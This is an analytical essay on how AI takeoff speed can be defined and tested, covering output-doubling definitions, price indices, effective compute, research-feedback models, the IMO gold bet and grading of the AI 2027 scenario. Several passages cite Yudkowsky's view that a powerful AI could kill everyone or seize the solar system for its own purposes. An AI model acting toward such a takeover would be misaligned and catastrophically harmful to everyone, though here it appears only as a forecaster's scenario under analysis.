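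This objection is weaker when the definition is used to test a prediction about output, and the forecaster's replacement is much harder to test. Under the replacement, a takeoff is slow to the extent that small failures give warning, AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed, many groups share the lead, and the world is already strange. The forecaster admitted that these conditions have no precise criteria, but preferred working to sharpen a definition that captures what matters to adopting a precise one that doesn't. Until somebody sharpens it, two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

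### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the definition in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky thought growth would most likely stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI converting the solar system to its own purposes counts as a one-year doubling.

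The two men did disagree about something the definition covers. But if Yudkowsky is right, no one will be alive to record the result, and until then ordinary growth is consistent with both views.

Yudkowsky argued that even impressive AI might produce only ordinary growth, because regulation holds back much of the economy. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He said much the same of aircraft, medical technology and housing. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world might end a few years before regulators were due to approve it. Christiano answered that AI could help people make more of many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it improbable that the whole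 world would.

Yudkowsky also complained that such predictions often come true, but not in the way forecasters imagined. For example, a nuclear pile did almost sustain a chain reaction before the first one succeeded, but only an hour before. In his hypothetical example for economic output, somebody uses fairly crude AI on social media to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing, and world output doubles over four years as a result. Researchers then develop a far more powerful AI, which kills everyone.

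That takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, but it is hardly the one he had in mind. His underlying claim about capability was that earlier systems could do practically the same things as a world-ending system, only a little less well. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month. A four-year doubling would be evidence for this claim only if gradually improving AI caused it, and the cause can't be identified from output figures alone.

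The same problem arose when Christiano suggested an earlier sign, growth in world output of 10 per cent in one year. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of recovery from a pandemic, when growth might jump from zero to 10 per cent. He agreed that 10 per cent growth clearly caused by widespread AI would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. An economist would still have to decide whether AI had clearly caused the growth. They went on looking for bets that would pay out sooner.

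### Gradual AI can reach output late

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact, and regulation or scarce equipment can delay the impact. But output could jump even without such delays. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it will barely show in the total until shortly before it dominates.

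In the discussion that followed, Christiano replied by working out how fast "much faster" has to be. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table holds human output at 100 and compares two growth rates for AI. Year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling.

| Year | AI output, tripling yearly | Total | AI output, quadrupling yearly | Total |
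|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.2 | 100 |
| −3 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.8 | 101 |
| −2 | 11 | 111 | 3.1 | 103 |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 12.5 | 113 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

AI output can grow at a steady rate in both a slow and a fast takeoff. If it triples every year, total output rises by 98 per cent in the four years before year 0, and 1 per cent annual growth in human output is enough to bring the increase above 100 per cent, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, total output rises by only half in those four years, so the takeoff is fast.

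Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year at the time, but listed several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this model implies. People and AI working together will probably produce more than they would separately. AI research also needs computers and training runs, so doubling the number of researchers won't double the results. Investment can't keep rising so quickly once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But while few people work on AI research, most AI systems might, and progress could then speed up long before AI output matched that of all human workers.

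After weighing these, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. But nearly all of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary, which suggests a weakness in the yes-or-no answer. If AI output grew slightly less than threefold a year in one world and slightly more than threefold in another, people might hardly notice the difference, yet the worlds could get opposite labels. A forecaster could keep the yes-or-no answer and also predict how much output will grow in the four years before the first one-year doubling. In the table, that growth is 98 per cent in one case and 50 per cent in the other.

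### Which goods count?

Economists can't add houses to software without giving each a price, so statistical agencies track the value of many goods and adjust for changes in prices. When some prices change much more than others, measured economic growth depends on which prices the agency uses, which economists call the index-number problem.

One critic applied this to Christiano's definition using a basket of goods, half of which AI makes far cheaper to produce. Once those goods cost a tenth as much, the other half makes up most of the basket's price. If AI made the first half 10,000 times cheaper instead of ten times, the total would barely fall any further, though the world would surely be very different.

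Suppose an economy makes 50 units of software and 50 of housing, each at $1 a unit. AI then lets the same workers make more software, and the price of software falls in proportion. The output and price of housing don't change.

| How output is valued | Software output × 10 | Software output × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the old prices | grows 5.5-fold | grows 5,000-fold |
| At the new prices | grows 1.8-fold | grows just under 2-fold |
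| Geometric mean of the two | grows 3.2-fold | grows 100-fold |

If the change takes a year, output doubles in that year at the old prices but not at the new ones. At the new prices, no improvement in software alone could double output. Whether this economy has had its first one-year doubling therefore depends on which prices the statistician uses.

The gap between the methods is normally small, because relative prices change little from year to year and statisticians can keep updating them. A fast takeoff would be the worst case for the index, since prices could change enormously before anyone updated it.

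Christiano thought a takeoff would fairly likely be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. One natural choice, in his view, is to treat human mental work in every field as equally valuable. He also imagined alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its expected future benefits, and he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on that measure. Nobody can observe those values, so a forecaster who wants a testable prediction has to name an ordinary index in advance.

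Still, this freedom is limited in ways that the freedom to rescale capability is not. In the first column of the table, housing didn't grow and software grew tenfold, so any reasonable index must give a figure between 1 and 10. If every good had tripled, every index would show that output had tripled.

Economic output is also useful to forecast even if it tracks capability badly. Lewis (2026) says in *General capability* that every available measure is of something related to AI capability but not identical to it. If that's right, economic indicators may be the least bad summary, because people care directly about what an economy produces, while few care about a benchmark score except as a sign of something else. But this is a reason to forecast output for its own sake, not to treat the result as a forecast of capability.

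### Output and productivity in late 2026

American figures show faster growth than in the 2010s but nothing like a takeoff. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in non-farm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, according to official data in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Total output in the same businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent, which would double it in about 19 years.

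Quarterly productivity figures can also change after publication. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported second-quarter productivity growth of 1.4 per cent, and by November the bureau had raised the figure to 2.1 per cent.

The improvement since 2019 is hard to attribute to AI, because the average includes several years before companies used language models widely. A lack of improvement wouldn't show that AI is weak, either. Research summarised by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, because businesses have to reorganise around them. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth at this stage, and Christiano's definition allows it.

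The figures do constrain anyone who combines a slow takeoff with an early date. Suppose a forecaster expects a slow takeoff, followed by a doubling of world output during 2030. Output must then also double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029 at the latest. If the world economy grows by about 4 per cent in 2026, it must grow by about 24 per cent a year for the next three.

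## Can capability be counted in compute or labour?

Output figures arrive late and depend on prices, so some theorists count what goes into AI instead. They describe a system by how much computing power it would have taken to build with older methods, or by how many human researchers it could replace, rather than rating its capability directly. People already count computing power and researchers, both on scales with a true zero.

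### Pricing progress in old compute

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If today's methods need a tenth of the computing power that 2020's methods needed for the same result, one operation today does as much as ten did in 2020. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026, better algorithms could match the early language model GPT-2 at predicting text with 1/700 of the training needed in 2019. By this measure, algorithms have doubled in efficiency about every nine months.

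This comparison can be made without a scale of capability. Someone has to judge that the new model predicts text as well as the old one, which only requires ranking them, and then count the computing each took.

The drawback of defining capability as effective compute is that some claims become true by definition. Each doubling of computing power then brings the same gain, one doubling of effective compute, so the rule from the 2010 essay could never be proved false. To be falsifiable, a theory would have to make a claim about how fast algorithms improve or about what a system with a given amount of effective compute can do.

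### From 20 per cent of tasks to 100

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, contains both kinds of claim. It tracks the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. He had considered measuring how long economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 per cent a year, but saw that output could lag far behind capability.

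The length of takeoff is then a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute the second AI takes to train than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

Davidson had little evidence to go on. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which would mean about 90,000 times as much compute. He got a smaller estimate, about 100 times, by comparing models with human brains. A brain 10 per cent bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so one ten times bigger would gain about 120, which seemed enough, and a model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training compute. Davidson admitted that this was a heroic extrapolation. It also brings back the problem of scale, because IQ points are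 ranks within the human population, spread along a bell curve, and it is unclear what 120 more of them would mean for anything outside that population.

To estimate the speed of takeoff, he began with a simple calculation in which investment rises but AI does none of the research. Effective compute then grows about threefold a year, and takeoff lasts eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks lengthened takeoff to twelve years, and letting AI automate research shortened it to five. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random from ranges, the median was about three years. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve and a half years in another tenth.

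Hardly any takeoff would refute a forecast that wide, but its assumptions can be refuted separately. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of the relevant algorithms doubled every two and a half years, which he called conservative. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it triples every year, or doubles every seven and a half months. They also cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of twelve to fifteen times a year, which would cover the ten-thousandfold distance in about three and a half years without any help from AI.

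No such check exists for the distance. To check it, someone would have to establish when AI could automate 20 per cent of tasks. Davidson conceded that this would be hard to measure, and the economy keeps adding tasks that did not exist in 2020.

### When the researchers are software

A smaller model isolates the feedback from software. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of the Hex experiments) published in 1995 for technology in general:

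dA/dt = d × L^m × A^(1−b)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and d is a constant. The other two letters stand for two familiar troubles of research:

- Researchers get in one another's way. If *m* = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.52 times as fast, because 2^0.6 is 1.52.
- Ideas get harder to find. If *b* = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes the same researchers 1.41 times as long as the last, because 2^0.5 is 1.41.

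With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down. Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = d × C^m × A^(1+m−b)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation from the first section, with exponent 1 + *m* − *b*. Growth is faster than exponential when *m* is greater than *b*, that is, when r = *m*/*b* is above 1. This ratio, the returns parameter, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

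In the example, r is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After each doubling of efficiency there are twice as many AI researchers, who together work 1.52 times as fast on a problem that has become 1.41 times as hard. The next doubling therefore takes 93 per cent as long as the last (1.41/1.52). In the table, *m* stays at 0.6, *b* varies, and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| r | *b* | Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years for ten doublings |
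|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 11% longer | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | the same | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 4.7 |

Crossing the threshold speeds up growth only modestly at first. With r at 1.2, efficiency takes seven and a half years to rise about a thousandfold, compared with ten years under steady exponential growth. The next thousandfold rise takes half as long as the first.

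The value of r does not determine the pace either. If *m* were 0.3 and *b* 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 97 per cent as long as the last, and ten of them would take 8.6 years. A theorist who says only that r is 1.2 has predicted that doubling times will shrink, but has said very little about how fast.

The notation is also easy to confuse, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the same derivation but uses r for the whole exponent, which is 1.1 in this example. Slowdown changes to acceleration at r = 1 under both definitions, so a mix-up is easy to miss until someone calculates a date.

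### Why the link to labour fixes the scale

Efficiency can also be rescaled. If an economist records the square of efficiency, B = A², then B quadruples whenever A doubles. A given amount of research now yields twice as many doublings, so r rises from 1.2 to 2.4, which makes the same software progress look far more explosive.

But doubling B, the square of A, raises A by a factor of only 1.41, so the computers can run only 1.41 times as many AI researchers. When software is measured by B, the loop therefore accelerates only if r is above 2. Switching to B doubles both the economist's estimate of r and the threshold, so the predicted date for each level of software doesn't change. We can't tell what a value of r implies for takeoff unless we also know how much labour a doubling of the output adds.

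A researcher measuring progress still has to decide which quantity to call A. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) suggests considering a series of measurements, its logarithm and its exponential, and choosing whichever should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. This rule excludes many options, but it doesn't distinguish a measure from its square, since the square of an exponential is also an exponential. The link to labour determines which of these to use.

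Cunningham and colleagues put an index of capability in the middle of the loop and get the same protection. In their version, progress accelerates by itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is r;
- how much research effort rises when capability rises;
- how much capability rises when efficiency rises.

Each of these is a ratio of percentage changes. Capability is a cause in the second and a result in the third, so multiplying the two cancels its units and gives the increase in research from a doubling of efficiency.

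### What the estimates of r rest on

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. In the table, the range for chess is two standard errors either side of the estimate, and the other ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
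| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers test proposed changes on volunteers' computers, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the research input and 255 ratings of successive versions between 2013 and 2024 as the output. They converted rating points into computing power using a rule from the Stockfish project that each doubling of computing power adds about 99 points. This avoids the old dispute over whether chess progress is linear or exponential, because it measures progress by how much hardware an earlier version would have needed to play as well.

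Even here, the estimate of r depends heavily on the method. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the output by that of the input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which gives 2.4, well within the range for explosive growth. A statistical model fitted to the whole series gave 0.83. The simple method is reliable when both series grow at steady rates, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

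The other four rows rest on very little data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of progress, covering between four and twenty-one years, and a count of the people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a wide prior that put r somewhere between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on that single observation. They derived the rate for SAT solvers from a statement in another paper's summary that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

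Counting authors is also a doubtful way to measure research. A narrow count of specialists grows fast in a young field because it starts from nearly zero, and that makes r look low. It also leaves out useful work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that language models have borrowed from heavily. A broad count grows more slowly and makes r look high, and it includes people whose work had nothing to do with the result.

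Long records don't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues also examined American productivity from 1948 to 2014, but research and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling *m* from *b*. They could still estimate r, at about 0.25, but only by assuming that research had some effect, because the data alone could not rule out that it had none.

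Davidson fitted his own model to AI software and got about 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative spending, using spending figures he called shaky. Nearly all the ranges in the table include 1, so someone who predicts that AI research will speed itself up and someone who predicts that it will fizzle out can both call their value of r well supported.

### A test on current AI

Cunningham and colleagues use newer data for their calibration. They take r to be about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

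If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a doubling of efficiency also doubles the productivity of AI research. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to 4.5 points, so productivity would have to rise by about 15 per cent a point, compounded continuously. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared, which means a doubling of efficiency makes research only one and a half times as productive. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power, but that the feedback has been getting stronger.

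This is close to what a testable theory should look like. It gives a threshold and a measured value, and it would still hold if the units changed. If Epoch halved the size of its points, the two figures would become 7.5 and 4.5 per cent.

The 4.5 points come from studies of how capability rose with training compute in earlier models, but the 9 per cent comes from recent models. The two figures therefore cancel only if the index has equal units across both parts of the scale.

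The verdict also depends on the inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5 to ten times a year. If the figure is ten and research effort still triples, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent already observed. But r could also be overestimated. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running these models makes up much of total research effort, that effort has grown far more than threefold, and r is lower. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running them.

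### Labour without experiments

In the small model, labour is the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much that input contributes at the margin. If labour's share stayed at a third, doubling labour with the same computers would raise research effort by only 26 per cent. The threshold for r would then be 3, and only the SAT solver estimate, among the central estimates above, would exceed it.

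That calculation assumes that labour can always make up for some of the missing computing power. Labour may become a worse substitute as the number of AI researchers grows, in which case even an r of 3 would not be enough for long. An attempt to measure how well labour and computing power substitute for each other was inconclusive.

Computing power can also grow, however. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops can produce an acceleration even when the software loop alone does not. They would be slower, because chips take time to build. A forecaster who says that "AI will accelerate its own progress" should therefore say which inputs are assumed to stay fixed. Otherwise, if one loop fails to produce an acceleration, the forecaster can always say that another loop was left out.

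### More workers or better ones?

More basically, Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that when A stands for efficiency, the model describes an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. More exactly, it describes a labour explosion, in which researchers become more numerous but stay the same quality. He thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors cleverer, and would presumably choose the best mix of improving efficiency and improving intelligence.

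The lower bound holds only if AI can already do the whole job of a researcher. If it can't, the tasks that none of the copies can do may limit how much extra copies add.

Capability could be converted into an equivalent number of copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a conversion rate, based on fairly old studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer. At that rate, a one-point rise on Epoch's index is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies, compounded continuously, so a ten-point rise would be worth as much as running between 4 and 20 times as many.

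That is plausible for small differences in capability. But Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly 29 points above GPT-4, so the same rule makes it equivalent to between 75 and 5,700 copies of GPT-4. GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve hours. It isn't obvious that any number of copies of GPT-4 could do what Opus 4.6 does, and the formula would give a figure even if none could.

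Compute equivalents have the same weakness, because the amount of computing power an advance is equivalent to depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old algorithm takes 2^n steps to solve a problem with n parts, and a new one takes n³. For ten parts, they take about the same number of steps. For twenty, the new algorithm is about 130 times as efficient, and for fifty, nine billion times. Something similar seems to happen with language models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite put the yearly gain in training efficiency at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over seven years, those rates would compound to 17-fold and 610-fold improvements.

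Some differences in capability can't be measured in compute, because no amount of it would make up the difference. Old Go programs that gained nothing from faster computers could not have matched their successors on any hardware. Davidson's model, by contrast, assumes that researchers with the ideas of 2020 could have trained an AI able to do all cognitive tasks, given enough compute and a few years to experiment with it. He lists this assumption among the model's limitations. If a necessary idea was missing in 2020, the gap between that year's AI and full automation can't be expressed as a multiple of compute, whether 10,000 or 100 million.

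Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would be enough with present methods. Much recent progress comes from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. Where answers are harder to check, performance might level off even as efficiency kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms and so feeds back into the loop, from broad capability, which drives the economy and need not feed back. In their model, narrow capability can accelerate without broad capability doing so. They also expect spurts that fade, because some gains have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of its chips' capacity can at most double that share.

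So "r is above 1" can be a definite claim about software, but it becomes a claim about takeoff only if we also assume that more efficient software keeps adding researchers who can do everything research requires.

### Why researchers want experiments

More historical data won't settle most of this, because AI has never done nearly all the research in any period on record. Labour and computing power also grew together over most of the record, so it is hard to tell which was responsible for progress. Some researchers therefore want to run experiments.

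The most direct experiment would randomly assign teams of AI researchers different amounts of labour and computing power, then measure how much each team improved the same training method. If teams twice as large made progress 1.5 times as fast, *m* would be about 0.58. Comparing teams with the same labour but different computing budgets would show how much a shortage of computing power holds research back. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents to replace some of the people. A survey would be cheaper still. It could ask research managers how much more they would get done with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If they said that both together would help far more than either alone, a shortage of computing power would hold research back a great deal.

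The parameter *b* is harder to measure. Ideally, an experimenter would have equally good teams try to improve the methods of 2020 and those of today, to see how much harder new ideas have become to find. But today's researchers already know what worked after 2020, and AI models trained on their papers have that knowledge in their training data.

Other proposals test the assumptions behind the model. One would measure how much past improvement came from better training data, since an AI that only rewrites algorithms could not repeat that part. Another would train models of several sizes with old and new methods to see whether the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. The largest models matter most for takeoff, but only a few companies can afford the training runs needed to test methods at that size.

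## Can dated milestones and speed ratios test a theory without a scale?

Forecasters have two common ways to predict AI progress without putting a number on capability. A milestone forecast gives a date for a named achievement, or the probability that it will happen by a certain date. A speed ratio compares how long research takes to get from one level to another with AI's help and without it. Neither method requires equal units of capability, because relabelling the levels doesn't change when anyone reaches them.

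### Looking for something to disagree about

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent part of their 2021 exchange looking for an event that one of them thought was much more likely than the other did. This was surprisingly hard, because both would mostly forecast the next few years by extending the same trends.

Yudkowsky tried to name events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, or programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect there would ever be many such programmers, and he thought a training run that large would come only after people had faced the main risk from AI. He offered his own bet in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, giving a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet before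 2045 unless the world was about to end.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students in which about 8 per cent of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI won gold in 2024. Christiano put the probability of that at about 1 per cent, and of a win by the end of 2025 at less than 4 per cent. He then looked through past exams and found that solving four problems was enough for gold more often than he had thought.

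Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his and Yudkowsky's final forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano gave this 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Both therefore thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano also gave 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem in the contest.

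### Gold in 2025

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. IMO coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result, though Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google had officially entered. Christiano conceded, but neither company's model solved the sixth problem, so his doubts about the hardest problem held up that year.

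The result was weaker evidence of AI's mathematical ability than the medal suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The exam normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 Chen rated the five that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Solving the five easier problems therefore required no new ability, and failing at the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. For this argument, Chen's ratings only have to rank the problems correctly. Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, since each had a single attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

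A milestone can also be reached by a route that its author didn't have in mind. A former contestant warned in the comments on Christiano's post that a program with dedicated methods for geometry and certain equations might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without being able to attempt the hard sixth problem. Another forecaster gave AlphaProof a 70 per cent chance of gold in 2025, almost entirely because the paper might suit it. The 2025 paper was lopsided, but the Google and OpenAI systems that won gold were general language models. The bet's wording would also have counted a specialised program, which would have been a less interesting result.

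The wording still caused disagreement. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano to a system built before the contest. On the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Some said it could if it had never seen them, while others pointed out that a model trained after a contest might have the answers in its training data. Christiano eventually said that only the 2025 contest would count. A gold medal won that July satisfied both wordings, but a model finished in September could have satisfied only Yudkowsky's, and the two men could then have disagreed about who had won.

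### How much did the medal decide?

Christiano said in advance how he would score the bet. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, and someone who had trusted them equally should then give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only an eighth of a bit, because his 92 per cent for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84. A commenter thought doubling was far too much and proposed a factor of 1.05 instead, because neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

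Trusting a forecaster more is different from believing the forecaster's theory of takeoff. Christiano addressed the theory too, saying that gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff (a fast and abrupt one) from 30 per cent to 50. If his overall probability of gold was 8 per cent, Bayes' rule implies that he gave gold about a 13 per cent chance in worlds heading for a hard takeoff and about 6 per cent in the others. By the same figures, no gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only to 28 per cent.

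No theory of takeoff yields the figures of 13 and 6 per cent. They come from one person's sense of how hard the problems were, and Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also explained why the result would bear so little on the larger dispute:

- There was almost no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate, so the result couldn't test the practice of extrapolating trends.
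- Companies had invested little in the field, so a jump there would be weak evidence about jumps in crowded, well-funded fields.
- Theorem proving had little economic value, so the result couldn't show whether large investments would precede powerful AI.

When the medal was won, one reader of the post said they had lost track of which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

### What a better question would do

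A calculation shows how much the choice of question matters. Suppose two theories start at even odds, and we want to reach 20 to 1 in favour of whichever is true. The last two columns give roughly how many independent questions of each kind this takes on average. The last two rows are invented.

| Kind of question | Probability under theory A | Probability under theory B | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Questions needed if A is true | Questions needed if B is true |
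|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the gold medal | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for A | 1.1 to 1 for B | 87 | 106 |
| Opposite expectations | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 for A | 4 to 1 for B | 4 | 4 |
| B almost rules it out | 50% | 1% | 50 to 1 for A | 2 to 1 for B | 2 | 5 |

Each number is the logarithm of 20 divided by the average logarithm of the change in odds across the two outcomes, weighted by the true theory's probabilities. In the first row, evidence accumulates very slowly because a gold medal, which would change the odds a lot, is rare, and the more common result of no medal barely changes them.

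Christiano suggested compensating for weak questions by asking more of them. If he gave each of eight events a 4 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12 per cent, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of two if none happened, and Yudkowsky by a factor of about one and a half if exactly one did. But this calculation assumes that the events are independent, and AI milestones usually aren't. One improvement in training could produce a medal in mathematics, another in programming and a record on a coding benchmark within a few months.

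The probabilities in the table are also simply given, though the hard part is deriving them from a theory. A gradualist who expects smooth progress on a benchmark doesn't automatically know what a model can do at each score. In the 2021 exchange, a commenter raised this problem with GPT-3, whose improvement at predicting text was nearly on trend. The commenter challenged anyone to show that they had used the trend to predict GPT-3's abilities, or could use it to predict the next new ability. Yudkowsky took the commenter's side. Christiano replied that he was happy to make predictions about money and benchmarks, and that anyone who thought these were the wrong measures should propose another. Yudkowsky answered that milestones are what matter, and that they are often hard to define even afterwards.

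Milestone forecasts also make it easy to accumulate correct predictions that show little skill. Yudkowsky complained of sceptics who say every year that some achievement is more than five years away. If the achievement eventually happens, they will have been right in most years, though they may still have been saying it two years beforehand. Counting their correct answers would make them look like good forecasters even if they never anticipated any achievement.

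### A whole chain of milestones

A forecast about one distant event can't be checked until the date arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* makes this complaint about Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. Its author gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but wishes that it had defined the event more precisely and said what should happen first. (The author put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 per cent.)

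AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the intermediate steps in dated instalments: AI agents struggle to find users, companies concentrate on automating AI research, coding is fully automated in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. It gives numbers for many of these steps.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. This figure is a speed ratio whose baseline is the scenario rather than unassisted research. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, two months after the release, but OpenAI reached it in October, six months after the release. Its valuation therefore grew at a third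 of the predicted pace, whether measured in dollars or in logarithms of dollars.

When models haven't yet reached the predicted level, there is no actual date to compare with the predicted one. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5. Measured in percentage points, models made 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19 per cent of the gain. Measured in log-odds, they made 16 per cent. The difference is small here, but a ratio of gains, unlike a ratio of times, depends on the scale.

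The project then had to combine 15 predictions. Weighting them equally gives a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the graders considered less informative about AI progress, so they grouped the predictions by category. That gave a pace between 58 and 66 per cent, depending on how they combined the categories.

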